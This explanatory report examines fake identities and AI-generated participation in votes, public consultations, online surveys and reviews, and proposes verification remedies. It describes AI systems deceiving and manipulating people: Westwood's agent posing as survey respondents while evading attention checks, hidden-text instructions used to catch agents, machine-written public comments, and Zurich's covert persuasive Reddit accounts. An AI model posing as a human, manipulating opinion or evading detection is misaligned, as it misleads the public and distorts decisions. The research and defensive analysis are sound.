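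A longer study tested whether a model could build the kind of relationship that a trust link is supposed to represent. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one a language model, after telling them that both were human. The model earned more trust and got people to comply with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample was small, and the result may not carry over from texting partners to colleagues, but it undermines the idea that the effort of maintaining friendships will keep attack edges scarce.

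Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to map social networks and win followers in the communities most open to them. But according to a later paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, effective operations still depend on people with local ties. Those people could also supply attack edges, and an attacker can pay for a link, as credit fraudsters paid for piggybacking.

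Operators can reduce the number of attack edges by counting only links that require more than a click, such as those between people who have worked together or met in person. This makes the network sparser, however, so newcomers and isolated people may be too far from a verified account to receive much trust. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by verifying accounts in many communities.

An operator can also require several kinds of evidence. In Prost's proposed system for scientific publishing, an author's score depends on the weakest of several signals. An author with 8 for endorsements, 8 for activity and 3 for confirmed results scores 3, and 10,000 fake endorsements would not change that. In his simulations, networks of fakes lost rank once their manipulation went beyond a low level. The rule also ranked honest authors less accurately, since someone with 9, 9 and 2 ranks below someone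 with three 4s.

### Newcomers and cheap names

A low score doesn't deter someone who can discard it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied communities where anyone can misbehave and return under a new name. Loiseau illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets any. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

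When names are permanent, people can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat, who gains one extra point once and then loses a point in every later round. But a cheat who can take a new name for free can return as a newcomer and collect 2 points in every round.

The community can defend itself by letting established members cheat newcomers in the newcomers' first round. An established member who cheats and changes names then gains one extra point now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round. Cheating no longer benefits anyone who values the next round at least half as much as this one. But every honest newcomer also loses a point, and the newcomer and the established member together earn 1 point instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating.

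In an earlier version, *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1998), Friedman and Resnick proved that if people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large community can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does. Members can't simply trust newcomers until somebody cheats, because in a large community somebody has always cheated already. The cooperation lost to this distrust therefore results from letting people change names easily, and members can't recover it by being more generous.

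An entry fee of more than 1 point would also make cheating unprofitable, so members could trust newcomers, but it would exclude people who expect to gain less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a free pseudonym that its owner cannot replace. Members don't learn who the newcomer is, but they know that this person has not been there before under another name. Maya's personhood credential has this property, because her phone always calculates the same pseudonym for a given site. The remedy depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, because someone with five could join the same site under five pseudonyms.

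Prost describes an older system called Sporas, in which newcomers start with the lowest possible score, so changing names never helps. Sporas needs no issuer, but all newcomers have to build up their scores, much as borrowers with thin credit files do. It doesn't stop a patient attacker from raising the scores of many names at once.

### Voting rules that ignore extra names

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under extra names. A simple example for choosing between two options, A and B, is that an option wins if it gets all the votes, and otherwise the operator tosses a coin. A supporter of A gains nothing by voting 1,000 times instead of once, because A wins either way if B has no votes, and the coin decides either way if B has any.

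The drawback is that 9,999 votes against one also lead to a coin toss, and no other rule of this kind can avoid this. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that A wins with *a* votes against *b*. If A has at least one supporter, that person could add a vote under another name, so *p*(*a* + 1, *b*) must not be higher than *p*(*a*, *b*). If voting must never hurt a genuine supporter's side, it must not be lower either. So the probability is the same however many supporters A has, as long as there is at least one, and the same reasoning applies to B. If the rule treats both options alike, A has a 50% chance with one vote each, and therefore with any other split where both options have support.

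If extra identities cost money, a voting rule can take vote counts into account without making fake accounts worthwhile. Suppose a phone-verified account costs $0.20, the price given earlier, and winning is worth at most $1,000 to any voter. The rule can then let each extra vote raise an option's chance of winning by up to 0.02 percentage points, which is worth at most $0.20. An option would need a lead of 2,500 votes to be certain of winning, or 2.5 million if winning were worth $1 million to someone. False-name-proof voting therefore suits decisions with small stakes, or those where one objection should be enough to keep an option from being certain to win.

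### Quadratic voting and split identities

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care about a question. Each participant has a budget of credits, and *v* votes on one question cost *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A minority that feels strongly can outvote an indifferent majority, but each additional vote costs more than the last, and the tenth alone costs 19 credits.

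Because the price of each additional vote rises, participants can buy more votes by splitting their credits among fake identities. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, or 100 votes by dividing the credits among 100 identities. Buying 100 votes with a single identity would take 10,000 credits. In general, *k* identities that split *B* credits equally can buy √(*kB*) votes, so an attacker with a fixed budget doubles its votes by using four times as many identities.

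This calculation applies when people can buy credits or move them between accounts. If every account receives 100 credits that nobody can transfer, 100 fake accounts have 1,000 votes against one person's 10. They would have the same hundredfold advantage under one vote per account, so quadratic voting is then as vulnerable to fake accounts as an ordinary poll.

Charging the same price for every vote would remove the gain from splitting credits, but it would also remove the limit on wealthy participants, because someone with 100 times the money could buy 100 times the votes. Prost gives the example of Steemit, a blockchain social network where users can buy influence by staking more currency. Research he cites found that many bots there were voting down other people's posts.

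### Discounting participants who act together

The operator can also reduce the weight of participants who seem to act as a group. If it recognizes that the 100 fakes belong together, it can charge them as though one person had bought all their votes. Their 100 credits then buy 10 votes, so splitting the credits among fake accounts gains nothing.

An operator rarely knows this for certain, so it has to estimate how closely participants' choices agree. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent answers that a set of similar answers is worth:

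effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the size of the group and *r* is the correlation between its members' answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. A hundred fake accounts with a correlation of 0.9 would count as 1.1 people. But 100 genuine members of a trade union with a correlation of 0.3 would count as only 3.3 people. So would 10,000 members, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

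Whether it is unfair to discount people who agree with each other depends on why they are being counted. If a site wants to know whether a restaurant is good, 10,000 people who all repeat one critic's opinion provide little more evidence than the critic does, so a heavy discount makes sense. If a town is deciding whether to close a hospital, 10,000 patients may agree because each of them needs it, and their agreement is no reason to give any of their interests less weight.

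A careful attacker can also avoid the discount more easily than a real community such as a union, whose members have no reason to disguise their agreement. The operator has to estimate correlation from past choices or social ties, so the attacker can have its fakes vote randomly on questions it doesn't care about and together on the one that matters.

Community Notes, the system on X for adding context to posts, does not have to identify groups of fake accounts. Prost explains that it selects notes that people with differing viewpoints rate as helpful. The software separates the part of each rating that reflects the rater's viewpoint from the part that reflects appreciation shared across viewpoints. Ten thousand fake accounts posing as members of one camp therefore do little to help a note that the other camp dislikes. The attacker needs convincing fakes in both camps, with rating histories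 that fit each camp's views. However, the method can reject an accurate note that only one camp finds helpful.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which accounts staff should inspect | Ranking by short walks from verified accounts, as in SybilRank | Links that fakes cannot obtain cheaply |
| Ranking articles or videos by popularity | Votes that share the capacity of trust links, as in SumUp | A trust network in which only a small share of members vote on each item |
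| Helping strangers trade safely | Pseudonyms that their owners cannot replace, or low starting scores | A reliable issuer, or newcomers willing to wait |
| Finding statements that opposing camps accept | Agreement across viewpoints, as in Community Notes | Enough past ratings to tell viewpoints apart |
| Dividing a budget by strength of feeling | Quadratic voting with credits that nobody can transfer | Proof of personhood |
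| Making a binding decision | One vote each | Proof of personhood |

A binding decision needs the simplest rule because the alternatives would take votes away from genuine people. SumUp loses some honest votes even when it works well, which matters little when ranking popular videos but could reverse a close election. The operator of a binding vote therefore has to focus on checking who takes part.

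Anonymous visitors to a poll or a public leaderboard of AI models usually have no trust links, past ratings or credentials, so most of these rules can't be applied to them. The operator can ask visitors to build a record before their votes count, or publish the result as a count of votes rather than of people.

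## Public comments, consultations and surveys

On paper, public comments on proposed US federal rules are not votes. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people send an agency their "data, views, or arguments" about a proposed rule, and the Administrative Conference of the United States notes that the agency must then consider the "relevant matter presented". If a comment shows that a rule would close rural clinics, the agency must address that point whether one person or 10,000 people raised it.

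The law article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* concludes that comments under false names are more of an annoyance than a serious harm. Unlike a vote, a comment is useful because of its content rather than who submitted it, so a false signature doesn't weaken a sound argument. The article adds that a tally of comments would misrepresent public opinion even if every comment were genuine, because commenters are self-selected.

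This reasoning is weaker when a comment reports experience. Someone who writes that she lost her health insurance under a similar rule is offering evidence, which is worthless if she doesn't exist. Officials also notice how many comments they receive, whatever the law tells them to weigh. Campaigners know this, and the article quotes one appeal to supporters: "Whoever gets the most letters in wins." An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of opinion more seriously. If they did, it would matter much more whether the commenters were real.

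### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, some submitted under invented identities and others impersonating real people, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021).

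Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, at about 49 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed these people had agreed to take part. One used stolen personal data that had been posted online.

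On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repealing net neutrality. Investigators did not identify the source of another 1.6 million. Fake comments against repeal therefore slightly outnumbered those for it.

The industry wanted so many comments in order to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to its internal documents. But the attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three more had agreed to pay $615,000. These penalties total more than the campaign cost, but they apply to the contractors, not to the group that hired them.

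The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. It said the false names did not matter because it had considered the content of the comments. Nobody has established whether the fake comments affected the result.

Early attempts to sort the comments by their text gave misleading results. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss put the totals at about 17 million for repeal and 5 million against. The second figure cannot be right if more than 9 million fake comments opposed repeal. He also cited analyses that found only 800,000 comments likely to be unique and authentic. Subtracting the fakes identified by the attorney general from the total leaves more than 4 million comments, many of them presumably form letters that real people had agreed to send.

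Asking people whether they sent the comments filed under their names can also mislead. In a GAO survey, 63% of respondents said they had sent their net neutrality comments, although about four in five comments on the docket were fake. This is probably because invented people with dead email addresses could not reply to the survey.

The FCC had a system for checking email addresses, but Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* found that only 3% of comments had definitely gone through it. The address example@example.com appeared on 7,513 comments, and another 9,190 gave an address without an "@" sign. The FCC recorded 475,482 comments at one second on the afternoon of July 19, nearly all variations on a letter supporting net neutrality. Pew cautions that filing in bulk is not in itself improper.

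### Machine-written comments in Idaho

Many of the fake comments in 2017 came from templates. In Weiss's example, a sentence has eight parts with three interchangeable phrases for each, which yields 6,561 (3⁸) versions. Analysts could recognize the pattern afterwards, so Weiss tested whether they could still identify fake comments if a language model wrote each one separately.

In October 2019 he chose a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments from previous consultations. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 comments, some of which described personal experiences. He stopped once they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments submitted, then told the agency and withdrew them.

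Weiss also asked 108 online workers to tell machine-written comments from others, after training them on easier examples. They classified the machine-written ones correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. The workers were not agency staff, who might have noticed errors about Medicaid. But the model was tiny by present standards, so close reading has probably not become a better test since. Weiss proposed CAPTCHAs as a remedy, but they are less effective now that software can solve them.

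### The South Coast campaign

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

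The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

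CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports the denial and some oddities in the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. As in New Mexico, a shared address proves little on its own. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people, and 4% of them agreeing to write would account for all 20,000 emails.

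Agency staff wrote to 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. That is too few replies to estimate the share of false comments precisely. If these five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%.

Even that range is too narrow, because 167 people did not reply. The share of false comments could be anywhere from 2% (3 of 172), if all of them had sent their comments, to 99% (170 of 172), if none had. Someone who is angry at finding their name on a letter may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending it. A denial can also be mistaken, since a person who clicked "send" months earlier may have forgotten. The replies are good evidence that somebody used a few names without permission, but they give almost no indication of how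 many comments were false.

The GAO's earlier survey of federal commenters had margins of error of nine percentage points or less. The South Coast agency would have needed about 120 replies to match that. At its response rate of 2.9%, it would have had to write to about 4,100 people, and the results could still have been biased because about 3,980 of them would not have replied.

The agency told Planning Magazine, for *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that the emails' language and metadata had made it suspicious. It did not conclude that AI had written them, and it said five replies were too few to judge the whole batch. In March 2026, CleanTechnica published a Sierra Club press release, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, which said 22 state and local officials had asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys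 to investigate. Takemura reported at about that time that no formal investigation had begun. Planning Magazine's later account mentions calls for an investigation but not the start of one.

The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area that used a rival platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people there who said they had not sent the comments in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

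The emails' effect on the South Coast vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said that they "made a massive difference". But Klink, as a consultant, has reason to exaggerate his success, and the board was under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

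### An AI that answers surveys

A survey is more exposed to fabricated respondents than a comment docket is, because an agency can ignore repeated copies of an argument, while a pollster has to count each repeated answer.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys as an invented person. It starts with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state, stores its earlier answers, and uses a language model to answer each question as that person would. It can also imitate human reading times and mouse movements, and type its answers one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

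Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks. It also avoided traps that use tasks a machine can do but most people can't. It declined 97.7% of these tasks, claiming not to know how when Westwood asked it to write computer code or quote the Constitution exactly.

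Westwood then added an instruction to favor one party while still reporting the invented person's own party accurately. The instruction to favor Republicans raised the share choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 from 38% to 97%, but barely changed the reported mix of parties. Adjusting a sample to contain the right number of Democrats and Republicans would therefore not remove the bias.

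Very few fake respondents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fakes would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The numbers are small because the leads were small, and ordinary sampling error could also have reversed those leads. With 1,599 respondents, the margin of error on a lead is about five percentage points, or 80 people. But averaging many polls tends to cancel out sampling errors, but not fakes that all favor one candidate. In Westwood's simulation of a series of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 fakes to each of five made a narrow lead look like a tie.

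The program can also distort research without being told to. In one experiment, researchers ask people whether they would support a military strike on a country, and tell only some of them that the country is a democracy. The program correctly guessed the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its answers showed 34 points less support for a strike when the country was described as a democracy, compared with 9 points less among people in an earlier study. A researcher might welcome the larger effect and not question it.

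### How many respondents are AI

Westwood showed that a program could answer a survey convincingly, but he did not show that this was common. To save time, he generated most of the answers without sending them through a survey website. He also did not try to place his program in a commercial panel, a pool of people whom a company pays to take surveys. An attacker would have to open accounts with the panel and wait for survey invitations.

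In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that survives in a panel on its own. They mainly object that Westwood tested only the second, whereas good panels track each member's devices and behavior over time. They also complain that he withheld his code, but he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

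Prolific also paid for a study that looked for AI responses in real survey panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not test the detector. The study used participants with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to less selective samples.

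*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers tried their tests on people they had met in person. They gave 12 tests to 211 of these participants and to several AI agents, then kept the five that caught agents without flagging many humans. One measured typing rhythm, and others hid an instruction in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. They then counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as a possible AI.

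| Source of respondents | Number tested | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates are higher than those in Prolific's study partly because the tests also flag people who paste in text or look up answers, which nobody did while a research assistant watched. If the five tests catch every agent, correcting for false alarms lowers Prolific's figure to 3.7% and Mechanical Turk's to 39.5%, so the choice of panel matters a great deal. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) accepted Westwood's warning and told customers that solutions existed, but a buyer would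 learn more from the independent test.

All six agents whose designers did not know the tests failed them. A seventh was never caught, but its designer knew every test and could practice on the survey. Running it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned only $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it to make money. That reasoning doesn't apply to political attackers, who aren't trying to earn the fee. At $6.23 each, the 52 fakes needed to reverse the most resistant of Westwood's polls would cost $324, plus whatever it took to get 52 accounts into the panel.

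People, as well as bots, cause much of the trouble in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money. He also found that some bought and sold Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook. Other respondents are honest panel members who ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question.

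A survey open to anyone through a public link has none of a panel's protections. In September 2025, Australian researchers opened one on foot care and expected about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had produced most of the fourth week's responses.

### Deciding whether numbers will count

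Before an agency opens a consultation, it should decide how it will use the number of responses on each side. If it wants only facts and arguments, it can say so on the form, avoid announcing totals for and against, and focus on reading the responses. A fake response can then influence the decision only by being persuasive, and staff can check any factual claim that might affect the decision.

If public support will influence the decision, the agency must define whose support counts. The South Coast rules affected residents of four counties, but people can send email from anywhere. Asking for a postcode, as one planner suggested to Planning Magazine, would help sort honest replies, but a dishonest commenter could look up a valid postcode.

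### Confirming by return message

The next step is to ask each sender to confirm their comment, as New Mexico's environment department now does. As soon as a comment arrives, the agency emails the full text to the address on the form, with one button to confirm the comment and another to disown it. The link should work only once, and opening it should not count as confirmation, because some mail systems open links automatically to scan them for viruses. A reminder a few days later will reach some people who missed the first email. People without email need another way to confirm, such as a letter or a phone call.

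Asking senders to confirm their comments soon after submission avoids most of the South Coast agency's difficulty. Senders still remember what they did, and the agency records an answer for each comment instead of guessing about 20,000 comments from answers about five. If an advocacy group delivers letters in bulk, the agency can require an address for each signer and write to the signers itself.

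In 2017, email confirmation would probably have worked better against the broadband campaign than against the student. The lead generators used real people's details, so the owner of any genuine email address they gave would have received a message about a comment they had never seen. But about 7.75 million comments came from disposable email domains, and a program could have confirmed those. The agency can report confirmations from such domains separately, but only a stronger check, such as a personhood credential, would limit an attacker who sets up ordinary-looking addresses.

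### Publishing counts by level of verification

An agency that publishes a total should show how much of it anyone has checked. Suppose it receives 20,000 comments:

| Status | For | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed at an address the agency already held | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Confirmed at an address given on the form | 1,900 | 2,600 | 4,500 |
| No reply, or no address given | 3,000 | 11,600 | 14,600 |
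| Disowned by the person named | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| All comments | 5,250 | 14,750 | 20,000 |

Of all the comments received, 74% oppose the proposal, compared with 56% of the confirmed comments. Neither figure measures public opinion, and many of the unconfirmed comments probably came from real people. Still, a board member who sees the whole table is less likely to assume that 14,750 emails came from 14,750 opponents. The 350 disowned comments against the proposal were not necessarily forged by its opponents, since a supporter could have forged them to discredit the other side.

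In 2021 the GAO recommended that ten federal agencies explain the limits of their comment data, and all ten have since done so. The FCC, for example, now lists which parts of a comment record it verifies.

### Grouping near-duplicates

Staff cannot read 20,000 comments equally closely, so they need to group those that repeat one another. Pew used cosine similarity, which measures how much two texts share on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a complete match). It treated comments that scored at least 0.95 as the same. By this measure, 6% of the 21.7 million comments it examined in 2017 were unique.

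Grouping comments should reduce repeated reading without discarding any of them. If 5,000 people send the same letter and 12 of them add a paragraph about their own wells, the agency should read the letter once and all 12 paragraphs. Software that keeps one example from each group and deletes the rest would lose the most useful part of the campaign. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the Administrative Conference also suggested inviting organizations to file one comment with many signatures. This saves time, but the agency still has to confirm the signatures if it plans to count them.

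Text matching works poorly on comments written by language models. When Westwood's program answered the same political question while posing as different people, the average cosine similarity between its answers was about 0.07. Staff can instead group comments by argument, so that 400 differently worded complaints about the cost of rewiring a house become one issue to answer. They then know which arguments to address, but not how many people hold each view.

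### Inviting people at random

An agency that needs to know what share of the public supports a proposal should choose whom to ask, for example by drawing addresses at random from a list of all homes in the area and mailing each one a single-use code. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit this way are probably immune to his attack, because a program cannot volunteer for them.

Suppose a region has a million homes and the agency invites 4,000 of them at random. An attacker who can collect mail at 100 homes would receive 0.4 invitations on average. To submit ten fake responses, the attacker would need access to mail at about 2,500 homes. In an open consultation, the attacker could submit ten fake responses without access to any homes.

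Random invitation costs more because the agency pays for printing, postage and reminders, and some households still won't reply. If 1,000 of the 4,000 invited households reply and 60% of them oppose the proposal, the margin of error is about three points, but only if those who replied resemble those who didn't. Without that assumption, opposition among all 4,000 could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. To check this, the agency can compare the ages and neighborhoods of the people who replied with census figures, and visit some of the households that didn't reply. An invited person can also let a chatbot fill in the form, but that affects only one response.

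Some questions are too technical to answer quickly. For a better measure of opinion, the law article on false comments recommends deliberative polling, in which randomly chosen people learn about an issue and discuss it before they answer. An agency that surveys a random sample, with or without deliberation, should still keep its open docket, because a sample of 1,000 residents may not include the one engineer who knows that a proposed heater won't fit in older apartments.

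### Free speech, anonymity and access

Efforts to stop fake comments can also make organized speech look suspect. Free Press's *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objected that the Administrative Conference's draft advice might denigrate mass comments as disruptive, and insisted that agencies not treat comments from real people like fraudulent ones. The groups said such participation was especially important for communities of color. An agency that counts only unique texts favors people with the time or money to write them.

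Online comments opened consultations to shift workers, carers and people with disabilities who could not attend a meeting, and each extra verification step will lose some of them. Others will stay away because they fear a data leak or reprisals. The planning scholar Nader Afzalan suggested to Planning Magazine verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This protects them from their neighbors and employers, but they still have to trust whoever verified them. An agency can have a separate body hold the names.

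In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would exclude AI more directly. It would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that an AI system is not a "member of the public". This is sensible for AI agents that comment on their own behalf, but an agency would have to guess which comments those were, and residents also use AI to polish their own comments. An agency can avoid guessing by sending a return message to ask whether the sender endorses the comment, regardless of who drafted it.

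## Online reviews, ratings and account reputations

A public consultation closes after a few weeks or months, but people can go on trusting a seller's rating or a programmer's record for years. An attacker therefore has reason to spend more time and money fabricating a rating or record.

### How past activity becomes standing

Platforms condense the history of an account or product into a number that strangers can read at a glance. A marketplace averages customers' ratings. Reddit, a discussion site, turns other users' votes on a person's posts and comments into a score called karma. GitHub, where programmers publish code, shows how many users have clicked "star" on a project. People rely heavily on these numbers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites studies in which reviews factored strongly into the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

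Fake ratings move an average most when few people have rated the product. If 20 customers gave a product 3.5 stars on average, 20 fake five-star ratings raise it to 4.25. If 1,000 customers gave the same average, the same fakes raise it only to 3.53. A platform can protect new products by starting each with 50 imaginary ratings of 3.5, and the 20 fakes would then raise the first product only to 3.83. But an excellent new product whose first 20 customers all gave it five stars would show just 3.93.

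An attacker can build a good record by behaving well for long enough, buy an account that somebody else has established, or get other accounts to endorse their own. A record built through good behaviour is accurate, and so is a bought one, except that it describes what somebody else did. Sellers do something similar when they attach a new product to an old listing so that it inherits a different product's reviews. In 2025, Amazon promised Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it would act against this practice, which the CMA calls catalogue abuse.

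### Reviews for sale

Osborne describes sellers who use Facebook and other platforms to offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews. Specialized websites run similar operations with people or bots. Research for the UK government in 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on online marketplaces were fake. Ott and colleagues estimated 6% for TripAdvisor in 2012, but the two studies covered different sites and used different methods, so they don't establish that fake reviews became more common. Both relied on reviews written before language models were in wide use.

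Counting AI-written reviews would not bring these estimates up to date, because honest customers also use chatbots and paid reviewers may write false reviews by hand. Shoppers need to know whether a reviewer used the product and was free to criticize it.

### Six million suspected stars

Endorsements are easier to study on GitHub, because public records show who starred which project and when. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers of stars find hard to avoid. Some sellers use throwaway accounts, so the researchers looked for accounts that had starred one project and done almost nothing else. Other sellers reuse accounts for many customers and have to deliver by a promised date, so the researchers also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects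 in which every project had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

This search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about four-fifths of them from groups acting together. Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so not every project that received these stars had paid for them. The researchers therefore counted a project as having run a campaign only if suspected stars exceeded 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's total. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

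He and colleagues tested how much the method missed by running it on a known malware operation, where it found 81% of the 847 projects and 76% of the accounts. They could not measure false alarms directly, so they checked how many of the suspected projects and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. 90% of the projects and 57% of the accounts had, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. This is good evidence that most of the projects were abusive in some way, but GitHub may have removed many for malware or piracy rather than for their stars. The researchers say the patterns alone do not justify punishing anyone. Even if the method were 99% precise, it would wrongly flag about 180 projects.

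Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024. In July, they involved about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars. Most seem to have promoted malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. One promoted project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected to be fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract genuine ones, by comparing each project's genuine stars in a given month with the fake and genuine stars it had gained earlier. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in genuine stars was associated with increases of 0.36% and 0.15%. A project that doubled its monthly fake stars could therefore expect roughly 5% more genuine stars the following month, compared with nearly 30% more if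 it doubled its genuine stars. After two months, the association between fake stars and later genuine stars turned slightly negative.

The reversal may occur because buying stars drives people away, or because maintainers who buy stars also neglect their projects and visitors leave as a result. Either way, stars are a poor purchase for a startup hoping to build a following. But a malware distributor has no use for a lasting following. About 84% of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so most of them needed to look popular only briefly.

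### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments, according to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalized treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to a post and a model picked the best, which an account posted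 after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These rates may overstate how persuasive the software was. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies disappointed them, the success rate among the remaining posts would be too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%, though this total may include follow-up comments that the draft left out. Users also award deltas during a conversation, and nobody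 checked whether their changes of mind lasted.

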